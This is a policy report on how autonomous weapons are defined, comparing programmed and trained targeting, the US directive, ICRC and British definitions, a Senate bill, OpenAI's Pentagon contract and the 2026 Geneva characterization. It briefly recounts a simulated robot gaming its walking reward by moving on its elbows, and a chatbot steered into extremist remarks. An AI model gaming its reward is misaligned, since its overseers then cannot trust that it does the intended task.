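# Definitions of autonomous weapons and systems whose behavior is learned

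## What is an autonomous weapon, and how does a trained one differ from a programmed one?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, for example by firing a gun at it or flying an explosive drone into it. Governments and humanitarian bodies define this broad category in different words. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, includes mines, certain ship-defense guns, and certain loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle an area until they find something to strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such weapons can be crude or complex and may or may not use artificial intelligence (AI).

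After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses force when its sensor readings match a target profile. The profile is the pattern of readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as the shape of a tank or the radio emissions of one type of radar. The person therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon should hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when. For decades, engineers wrote the profiles and the surrounding rules by hand. In some newer weapons, part of the behavior comes from training on data, and it is an open question whether the existing definitions and legal duties fit these weapons.

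### The steps of an attack

An attack consists of steps that a person or a machine can perform. In detection, a sensor picks out something from its background, such as a warm spot on a hillside. Identification is classifying that spot as, for example, a tank, a tractor or a campfire. Selection is choosing a particular tank to strike, and engagement is the strike itself. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) adds tracking, which means following an object as it moves, and uses "selection" to cover every step before the use of force.

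With an ordinary remotely piloted drone, a pilot watching a video feed does nearly all of this. Some states have bought sentry guns for their borders that detect, identify and select people by themselves but wait for a human to authorize the shot. Other systems only highlight likely targets on an operator's screen. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) surveyed this range for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to the ICRC, the survey found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of those, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic recognition only to advise a human operator.

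A weapon is autonomous if no human decision comes between the selection of a target and the use of force. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a missile that steers itself around mountains is not an autonomous weapon on that ground alone. The ICRC also excludes a missile that "locks on" to a target defined in advance. That exclusion matters a good deal in classifying the drones now flying in Ukraine.

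### The treaty talks and the law of war

Governments negotiate about these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. The parties held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's mandates year by year. The mandate for 2024 to 2026, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) conference document, is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Among other matters, the group took up a working description of which weapons count as LAWS, known as the characterization.

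The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement at a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). In November the treaty's Review Conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, as a compromise, the GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

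International humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to every weapon. The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. In the ICRC's reading, these duties fall on people and cannot pass to a machine, so a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

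### Rules that somebody wrote

The older kind of weapon follows instructions that a person wrote and another person can read. According to the ICRC, many air-defense systems use sensors to detect an incoming object, and their software fires if the object is moving within a certain range of speeds and along a specific trajectory. On a ship, the whole rule could be a range of speeds and a maximum distance between the ship and the object's projected path.

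Each quantity in such a rule has a meaning, so if the gun fires at an airliner, investigators can find the line responsible and see which number was too permissive. The rule may be bad, and a program with thousands of rules can behave in ways its programmers did not expect. But what the weapon treats as a target is written down before anyone switches it on.

### Weights set by training

Machine learning replaces some of those written rules with a procedure for finding rules. In its 2018 primer for CCW delegates, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) explains that a conventional program follows if–then rules, while a learning system is given a goal and uses data to adjust its behavior to reach it.

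Most current image recognition uses a neural network. A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. These pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. The last layer outputs a score for each possible label, such as "tank" or "truck". Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are too.

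Supervised learning fixes this with labeled examples. Developers show the network a picture that a person has labeled "tank", measure how far the scores fall from the right answer (this measure is the loss, L), and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the amount by which the loss changes when that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The cycle repeats over a very large number of pictures. ImageNet, a civilian collection, holds over 14 million labeled images in some 20,000 categories. The developers stop when the scores on test pictures are good enough. They never specify that a tank has a turret. The network may rely on turrets, tracks, or the mud that tanks leave behind, and whatever it relies on is spread across all of its weights. Unsupervised learning works without labels by grouping examples that resemble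 one another, and people then decide what the groups mean.

Reinforcement learning is the method for teaching a system how to act. The developer supplies a reward, a number that rises when the system does well. The system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its weights toward those that produced higher rewards. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way by playing 4.9 million games against itself. The method can also produce odd behavior, as in a case the ICRC describes of a simulated six-legged robot rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. The robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, which kept its feet off the ground entirely.

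People still choose the training examples, the list of labels and the reward. They also usually write the rule that turns a score into an action, such as "attack only if the score for *tank* exceeds 0.9". Similarly, the ICRC noted in 2019 that self-driving cars generally used learned software to see and written rules to decide. "Programmed" and "trained" therefore describe parts of a weapon more accurately than whole weapons, and a definition that classifies every weapon as one or the other will be hard to apply to most real designs.

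A trained network whose weights stay fixed is an ordinary calculation, like a programmed one, and will normally return the same scores for the same picture every time. The difference is that it has no readable rule, so people have to test it on pictures to find out which ones score above 0.9.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

In most civilian products, training ends before use begins. Such a system is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change after deployment. Freezing is practical for weapons because running a trained network takes far less computing than training one. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed more than 5,000 specialized processors to train and four to play. This difference helps explain how a cheap drone can carry a network that took a large effort to train.

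A system can instead use online learning, in which its weights keep changing during use, so its behavior in the evening may differ from its behavior that morning. The ICRC warns that combining training with use tends to increase errors, and points to a chatbot that users quickly steered into extremist remarks. Many systems fall in between. Developers collect new data, retrain the network at base and load the new version before the next flight, so the weapon's behavior changes from week to week even though each version is frozen during use.

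A frozen system has a different problem, because its weights stay fixed while conditions change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. It may perform worse in the tropics, sometimes because of variations that a human observer would consider irrelevant. Programmed weapons also encounter conditions that their designers did not foresee, but a weapon that checks radar signals against a stored list will find no match for an unknown radar. A typical trained classifier spreads its scores over the labels it has, even when the camera shows something that fits none of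 them.

### Four example weapons

Four simplified designs illustrate the differences. In each, an operator sets an area and a time period, within which the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

| Example | What a person wrote | What training supplied | What changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing munition | A library of radar signals, the tolerance for a match, the flight and attack rules | Nothing | Nothing |
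| Classifier drone | The list of target labels, the score needed to attack, the flight and attack rules | Weights that turn camera images into scores | Nothing; the weights are frozen |
| Maneuver drone | The target library, the reward, the simulator | Weights that turn sensor readings into movements and the moment of attack | Nothing; the weights are frozen |
| Field-learning drone | The labels, the attack threshold, the procedure for updating the weights | The starting weights, then further changes during use | The weights |

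The radar-homing munition in the table is modeled on a real type of weapon. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, seeks out radars with what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call simple tracking functions. The munition in the table detects transmissions and dives on the source of the first one that matches its library, which an engineer can print for a lawyer to read.

Suppose the classifier drone's operator has chosen the label "tank" and the attack threshold is 0.9. The camera passes over a vehicle, the network returns a score of 0.93, and the drone dives. People wrote only the label and the threshold in this target profile. The rest is in the network's weights, which were learned in training and produced the 0.93.

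The maneuver drone recognizes targets using the same printed library as the radar-homing munition, but training governs how it attacks. Its developers might have given it points for each radar destroyed, subtracted some for time spent and subtracted many for being shot down. After many simulated flights, it may have learned to wait behind a ridge and strike when the radar's crew is changing shift, although no one wrote that behavior into its program. The timing affects who is standing near the radar when the warhead explodes, so learned behavior can affect civilians even where the choice of target is entirely programmed.

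The field-learning drone starts as a copy of the classifier drone and then keeps training on what it observes. If vehicles that score as tanks often appear near a certain type of truck, the updates may raise that truck's score. A truck that the drone would have ignored at launch could pass the threshold two hours later, even though nobody has changed the label or the threshold. A similar drone keeps its weights fixed but stores recent observations in a memory that affects its later decisions, so its behavior also changes during use.

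### What is in service

Most autonomous weapons whose use is well documented are programmed. The ICRC says that air-defense systems generally run on simple, rule-based software, though it is concerned about an apparent trend toward more complex AI in autonomous weapons. Militaries typically aim such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

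Trained recognition entered combat by another route, through drones in the war in Ukraine. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen still described machine learning in weapons as experimental, although some form of automatic target recognition had existed since the 1970s. Heavy jamming in Ukraine cuts the radio link between a pilot and a drone, often just before impact, and onboard software can finish the dive without the pilot. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy (2026) interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, and describes how autonomous terminal guidance was progressively added to small piloted attack drones in response to jamming. The finding is solid, but it doesn't show that these drones use trained recognition, since terminal guidance can rely on a simple tracker that follows a patch of contrast across a screen.

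Other accounts do specify learned software. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in March 2025, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, that the range of onboard recognition had grown from 300 meters to an average of about one kilometer in combat, and that the models needed a constant supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate. The range figures do not measure how often the recognition is right. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites a British forces broadcaster's report that machine-learning algorithms work in the final several hundred meters of an attack. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The dates and distances are thinly sourced, but it is reasonably safe to conclude that trained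 recognition now guides large numbers of weapons in combat.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that drones with machine learning still relied on an operator for tasks such as identifying targets, and for retraining the model when conditions changed. A drone that only tracks a vehicle its pilot has already chosen falls outside the ICRC's definition. Among well-documented weapons, then, there is little overlap between those that are autonomous and those that are trained.

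Evidence for weapons that are both autonomous and trained is weaker, and much of it comes from interested parties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two loitering munitions, Russia's Lancet and Turkey's Kargu, among deployed AI-enabled systems, but the deployment of the aircraft does not establish what their software does in an attack. They write only that the Lancet "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports a Ukrainian ministry's description of its own program, in which long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment in live video. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that has reason to publicize a confirmed case, wrote in the March 2025 version of its *Frequently asked questions* that there were no verified reports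 yet of weapons choosing and attacking targets without human approval.

*AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a user identified as "Mex," who said his drone's onboard model had learned vehicle types from a large stock of images. He said he could set an approximate waypoint several kilometers away, and the system would zero in on the target once it was in view. The software was only completing his decision if he had already chosen a particular vehicle, but it was selecting the target if he had chosen a place and left the model to find a vehicle there. The same trained network can serve for either, which suggests that the remaining step to autonomous target selection may be small.

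## What do national and humanitarian definitions assume about how a weapon picks its targets?

Most official definitions classify a weapon by what it does after a person switches it on. The United States and the ICRC do this, as does a bill that a US senator introduced in June 2026. Britain for some years reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand what their commander wants. The definitions based on what a weapon does don't mention programming, so they apply about as easily to a trained drone as to a munition with a preset list of radar signals. These texts do assume that people know in advance how a weapon will recognize its targets, but mainly in the category of semi-autonomous weapons and in the duties that accompany the definitions.

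### Definitions by function

Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is internal Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons rather than law, so the department can rewrite it. Under the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), a weapon system is autonomous if, after a person has activated it, it needs nothing more from a human operator to "select and engage targets". The definition also covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, if they can attack without that person's input. The policy does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

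The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised the 2012 directive, keeps the earlier definition almost unchanged. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the drafters dropped "human" before "operator", but that the glossary still defines an operator as a person. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called the revision the first major policy update since then. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handles the policy, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz's description is more accurate for the definition.

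The glossary changed more. Between 2012 and 2023, the definition of "target selection" changed from the determination that a target "is to be engaged" to the identification of a target "for engagement". The drafters also added a definition of "specific target group". Both changes affect how the definition of an autonomous weapon works for weapons whose behavior is learned.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). In a letter to the secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego expressed worry about the speed of the rewrite and asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing or curtailed commanders' use of judgment (Gallego 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has published a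 new text, so this section examines the 2023 wording.

The ICRC's current definition, which dates from 2021, covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Unlike the Pentagon, the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. It also describes these weapons as matching sensor readings to a target profile.

Three days after the presidential memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate. Its definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention by a human operator or communication with one. Read literally, the "or" means that the definition includes a drone that only draws a box around tanks on its pilot's screen, because it identifies targets by itself, and a missile that homes in on a ship its crew has chosen, because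 it engages by itself. Yet the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the same drone fits both categories. The paragraph after the definition goes back to "select and engage", which suggests loose drafting more than an intent to regulate every system that identifies targets.

The overlap causes limited problems within the bill because the main design rules apply to both categories. Those rules cover only weapons that use artificial intelligence to generate, recommend or engage targets, or for similar tasks, while the directive has no such limit. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. The statute does not require the system to learn, so it is unclear whether a munition that matches radar signals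 against a printed list would qualify.

Schiff's bill also revives a safeguard from 2012 that the department left out in 2023. The 2012 rule barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost its radio link, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. Under the heavy jamming in Ukraine, this rule would let a drone finish its pilot's attack but not look for another target. The bill extends the safeguard to autonomous weapons. This comes close to forbidding them, whenever the link fails, to select their own targets, which is what makes them autonomous.

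### A definition by understanding

The British Ministry of Defence's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and revised in 2017, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action to bring about the result its commander wants. The ministry added that the aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, although its individual actions might not be. If a commander told an aircraft to keep a supply road closed overnight, it would meet this definition only if it could work out that it should watch the bridge, let an ambulance through, and return to base if a ceasefire began at midnight.

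No weapon in service could do this in 2011 or 2017. British ministers could therefore say truthfully that the country had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, without ruling out weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous. A House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that the British definition differed from those of other governments. Another Lords committee found that by 2023 the government had no operational definition. China's negotiators in Geneva have also required much more of an autonomous weapon than selecting and engaging targets, though their criteria concern learning.

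Language models have made the British test harder to dismiss as science fiction. A current model can respond to a written order with clarifying questions and then a plan. Scale AI already promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and execute multistep actions, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026. Weapons inspectors have no way to determine whether such a model understands the order, but they can at least check whether a drone fires without anyone's approval. This is a strong practical reason to define autonomous weapons by function.

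### Automated and autonomous

The British doctrine contrasted autonomous systems with automated ones. An automated system responds to sensor input by following predefined rules, and a person who knows the rules can predict the result. A thermostat is automated in this sense, as is a ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed.

Delegates in Geneva had trouble from early on separating autonomous weapons from automated ones. After three years of expert meetings, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute interviewed Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford. Conn (2016) reported in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that delegates trying to draw the distinction usually cited only two or three deployed examples, including Israel's radar-seeking Harpy. Roff said that in many cases the difference was not clear. Harpy is one such case, since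 Just Security argues that it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it would be classed as automated under Britain's 2017 doctrine.

Training makes it harder to distinguish automated weapons from autonomous ones because it separates properties that used to occur together. The radar-homing munition follows written rules, anyone who reads them can predict its behavior, and it understands nothing. The classifier drone understands nothing either, so it is not autonomous in the British sense. It is also doubtful whether it is automated, because its frozen weights are predefined rules in one sense, but nobody can predict from reading them how it will score a muddy tractor.

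British doctrine from 2011 allowed for very complex software. It counted a system as automated as long as someone could show that it logically followed rules and lacked a human level of situational understanding. A manufacturer could argue that multiplying and adding numbers is following rules, which would make every frozen network automated. The classifier drone would then belong to a category valued mainly for its predictability. The maneuver drone raises the opposite difficulty because its individual actions may surprise its developers. The doctrine treated such surprises as a feature of machines that understand intent, but the drone has only learned which movements earn a high reward.

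The US directive avoids the problem of separating automated weapons from autonomous ones, because it counts any munition that selects and engages targets without an operator as autonomous, however simple its software. The 2012 version applied to guided munitions that could "independently select and discriminate targets", and the 2023 version changed this to munitions "capable of automated target selection". Replacing "independently" with "automated" does not move weapons between categories under the directive, though it could have done so under the British doctrine.

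The table applies the four definitions to two of the example weapons and to a piloted drone whose software highlights tanks but leaves the attack to the pilot.

| Definition | Test | Radar-homing munition | Classifier drone | Piloted drone that highlights tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2012 and 2023 | Can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
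| ICRC, 2021 | Selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| U.S. Senate bill S.4697, 2026 | Can identify, select or engage targets without further human intervention | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, read literally |
| British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | Understands higher-level intent | Automated | Not autonomous, and doubtful whether automated | Not autonomous |

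### Does the wording presuppose preset targets?

One candidate is the word "activated". Under the definition, only human intervention after activation matters, so it makes no difference whether people beforehand typed in a list of radar signals or labeled a hundred thousand photographs. The classifier drone is therefore autonomous for the same reason as the radar-homing munition. The field-learning drone is autonomous too, even though the set of trucks it would attack can change after launch, because the definition does not require the target profile to stay fixed after activation.

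The ICRC's phrase "target profile" comes closer to assuming that the target is set in advance, because a profile sounds like something that exists before the strike and that a person could read. The term still works for a trained classifier if it means whatever the network would accept as a target, but nobody can write out a profile in that sense.

"Select" is the most difficult word. Roff asked Conn, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Detecting and selecting are separate steps in principle, but in a weapon with no human in between, one event can do both. When the classifier drone's score passes the threshold, the drone detects a tank and selects it as a target at once. The radar-homing munition does the same when a signal matches its list, so this ambiguity is older than machine learning.

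The 2012 glossary defines selection as a "determination" that a target is to be engaged. Someone could argue that the engineer who wrote "attack anything above 0.9" made the determination and that the drone merely carried it out. The drafters cannot have meant this, because it would remove almost every weapon from the category, including Harpy. The 2023 glossary makes the argument harder to sustain by defining selection as identifying a target for engagement. The drone plainly does this when it identifies an individual tank that no person has seen. But this wording also brings selection closer to mere recognition, which a semi-autonomous weapon may also perform, and so makes Roff's question harder to answer. The ICRC's definition avoids the question because its "select" already includes detection.

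The word "select" would fit even less well if a weapon had no recognition step. Developers could train a single network to turn a drone's camera images directly into steering commands, with no label or score for "tank". Observers could tell what the drone had selected only by watching where it flew. The functional definitions would still cover the drone because it would attack without an operator, but a rule that required a check between selection and engagement could not be applied, because the system would have no distinct point between the two.

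Roff's own research used a scale with more than two values. She compiled a database of 284 weapon systems from major manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She coded each for about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing and target identification, and grouped these into three indices: self-mobility, self-direction (related to target identification) and self-determination (related to setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, and few if any had self-determination. These indices describe a weapon better than a single verb does, though a law needs a cutoff. In 2016 Roff expected militaries to want systems that learn while deployed and can take on "vaguer tasks".

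The assumption of known targeting is clearer in the Pentagon's second category, semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense explains that a specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type or model of tank. An operator who gives the classifier drone the label "tank" and sends it to search a valley has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is autonomous.

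But a network trained to recognize tanks cannot tell one formation from another, so the operator directs the weapon at a chosen formation by deciding where and when to launch it. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent after a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the group, and the directive does not specify how cohesive a group must be. Similarly, the directive counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The category therefore relies on people knowing what a trained seeker will respond to, and they know this less well when no one can read its target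 profile.

The word "intended" adds another difficulty. If a trained seeker drifts from the tank its operator chose to a nearby tractor, the weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous because no one intended the drift, and the mistake counts as an unintended engagement. Intention can also change how the same hardware is classified. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Under the directive, such a drone can skip the senior review required of most autonomous weapons only if it has no mode in which the department intends it to function autonomously. This rule is sensible for a mode that a user can see and set, but less helpful for unrequested behavior that results from training.

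### Silence about technology, and what it leaves to the duties

The drafters seem to have left out programming and learning on purpose. In a 2017 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that states should describe these weapons without technological assumptions that later developments could make obsolete. Experience so far supports this argument. Carter signed the directive when neural networks had only just begun to win image-recognition contests, and its definition needs no change to cover the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and according to Just Security, it can reportedly use AI to select and engage targets without an operator. If the reports are right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under both the American definition and the ICRC's.

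A definition tied to written rules would miss the V2U, and one tied to machine learning would miss Harpy. Under either definition, manufacturers would also have a reason to describe their software in whatever way kept it outside the definition. Most designs mix trained and programmed parts.

The same label covers a munition whose targets an engineer can list and one whose targets nobody can list, even though the two need different checks. Defenders of the wording can reply that a definition only has to decide which weapons the policy covers, and that the policy's duties can address the differences between them. This works only if those duties suit trained weapons.

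The directive uses the language of programming in the duties it sets out. Before development begins, senior officials consider a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" when judging the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The directive's open-ended list of causes of failure includes coding errors but not flawed training data. The rules on later testing refer to a "state transition matrix", a table of the conditions a system can be in, such as searching or attacking, and how it can move between them. Engineers could write such a table for the classifier drone, but retraining the network might leave the table unchanged even if the drone now mistook tractors for tanks. A broader duty to test any further changes still applies to the retrained drone.

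The 2023 drafters were clearly aware of trained systems. They added requirements for data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for tests confirming that AI algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which seems to mean retraining. The current central definition therefore does not presuppose programmed targeting, though the rules around it partly do.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

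In early 2026 OpenAI relied on Directive 3000.09 to explain the limits on its own product. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. OpenAI reached an agreement and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the Department of Defense's secondary name, in effect since September 2025.

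The published clause allows the department to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or "Department policy" calls for human control. The clause cites the directive, dated 25 January 2023, as requiring rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

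The restriction on autonomous weapons applies only where some rule requires human control, and the directive contains no such general rule. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than requiring control, and it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. When the department released the directive, Horowitz said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive comes closest to requiring human control in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, under which an operator must keep control over the selection of targets. Unless another law or policy requires human control, the clause restricts OpenAI's system mainly where the department has already classified a weapon as semi-autonomous.

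OpenAI also told the public that the contract refers to today's laws and policies on autonomous weapons, so that later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued that the published wording does not achieve this. They cite a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce a railroad's promise of free lifetime travel to a couple after Congress banned free passes. The case fits poorly because the ban made it illegal for the railroad to keep its promise, whereas a more permissive directive would not make it illegal for the department to keep a stricter promise to OpenAI.

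Their reading of the clause itself is more persuasive. The sentence that cites the directive describes what the directive requires, and does not commit the department to that version. The date is some evidence that the parties had the 2023 text in mind, and OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Even if a court held the department to the 2023 directive, the ruling would preserve a duty to test weapons and add no new limit on their autonomy. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also thought that the published language allowed all lawful use and added little else. Unless an unpublished clause prevents it, the rewrite that the president ordered in June could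 change what the contract forbids without anyone amending the contract.

OpenAI has another safeguard that does not depend on the directive. The company said it was not deploying its models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard drones, where they might be used in lethal autonomous weapons. It runs them instead on infrastructure where it can check their use. This is a real obstacle, since a drone with a jammed radio cannot reach a model in a data center. But the Pentagon's definition covers weapon systems, which, as Conn noted, include far more than the platform that fires. A distant model that chose targets and sent them to munitions without an operator's approval could be part of such a system. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, and argues that the definition needs updating to do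 so.

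## What did states agree in Geneva in 2026 about which weapons count?

States agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in paragraph 25 of the report that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted on the night of 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A weapon counts even if people set general parameters for its targets, such as a type of vehicle, but not if the people responsible for an attack have themselves determined the specific target or a specific group of targets. The same criteria apply whether engineers wrote the weapon's behavior or training produced it, but using them requires finding out what the weapon can do, which can be difficult if the weapon was trained.

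The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called paragraph 25 a working characterization. It is not part of a treaty, and under subparagraph (c), states may reach a different understanding later. The paragraph determines which weapons the rest of the report covers. A weapon outside it must still comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), but the report's additional measures for LAWS would not apply. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the July version of the paragraph "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it, because all the later provisions build on it.

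### From the rolling text to paragraph 25

The last year of talks started from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, a draft that in den Bosch revised as delegations commented. It described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. The combination had to be one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. Three notes followed:

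- Point A kept a system in the category even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets.
- Point B kept it in even if a particular use killed nobody.
- Point C allowed for later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of systems.

The December draft had no exception for specific targets.

In den Bosch presented changes to observers on 28 January, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, and delegations debated the draft again in March. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a second rolling text from June, draft final reports from 7 July and 3 September, and two sets of suggestions from the chair in between. The characterization was paragraph 25 from the July draft onward, but the numbers of later paragraphs changed. In den Bosch deleted the old paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacturing among other matters, on 3 September because some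 delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Accounts from that week therefore give different numbers for the same clause.

He held paragraph 25 back from that day's debate for more work. On the evening of 4 September he read several understandings of it into the record, then suspended the meeting and asked delegates to "stop the clock". The report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) is dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The UN's transcripts of the debates are machine-made and unofficial, so they are better evidence of each delegation's position than of its exact words.

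### Weapons made of several parts

The words "functionally integrated" concern how much equipment counts as one weapon system. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a valley, a computer in a command post picks out a rocket launcher in the pictures, and a munition flies to the coordinates the computer sends. Together these machines identify, select and engage a target, so the combination would count as a LAWS under the December draft if it could do this without a person's approval.

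Delegations argued more about the phrase than about the idea. Israel found the phrase ambiguous and possibly too broad, and the United States suggested referring to components whose integrated functions enable the system to act. In den Bosch then proposed components that "operate together", which Denmark found more precise and Israel called a positive step, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. New Zealand had said the day before that it could be flexible about the wording if the text still covered components that together make the three functions possible.

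The choice of wording makes little difference to most weapons. If anything, "operate together" is the broader phrase, because two systems can operate together for one night without being integrated. A remote AI model that sends targets to a launcher could fit either wording.

### Identify, select and engage

The Pentagon's definition uses two verbs, "select" and "engage", and the ICRC's uses "select" and "apply force". The Geneva text adds "identify" and joins all three verbs with "and", so a system counts only if it can perform every step. That excludes a piloted drone whose software only highlights tanks, which Senator Schiff's bill would include if read literally.

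The extra verb, "identify", probably excludes few weapons, since a machine that selects its own targets usually has to recognize them first. Mines are harder to classify. A pressure mine explodes whether a farmer or a soldier steps on it, so it is hard to argue that it identifies anything, yet the ICRC's own definition includes mines. A drone steered by a single network with no recognition step could raise a similar dispute, although flying at some vehicles and ignoring others would be good evidence that it was identifying targets.

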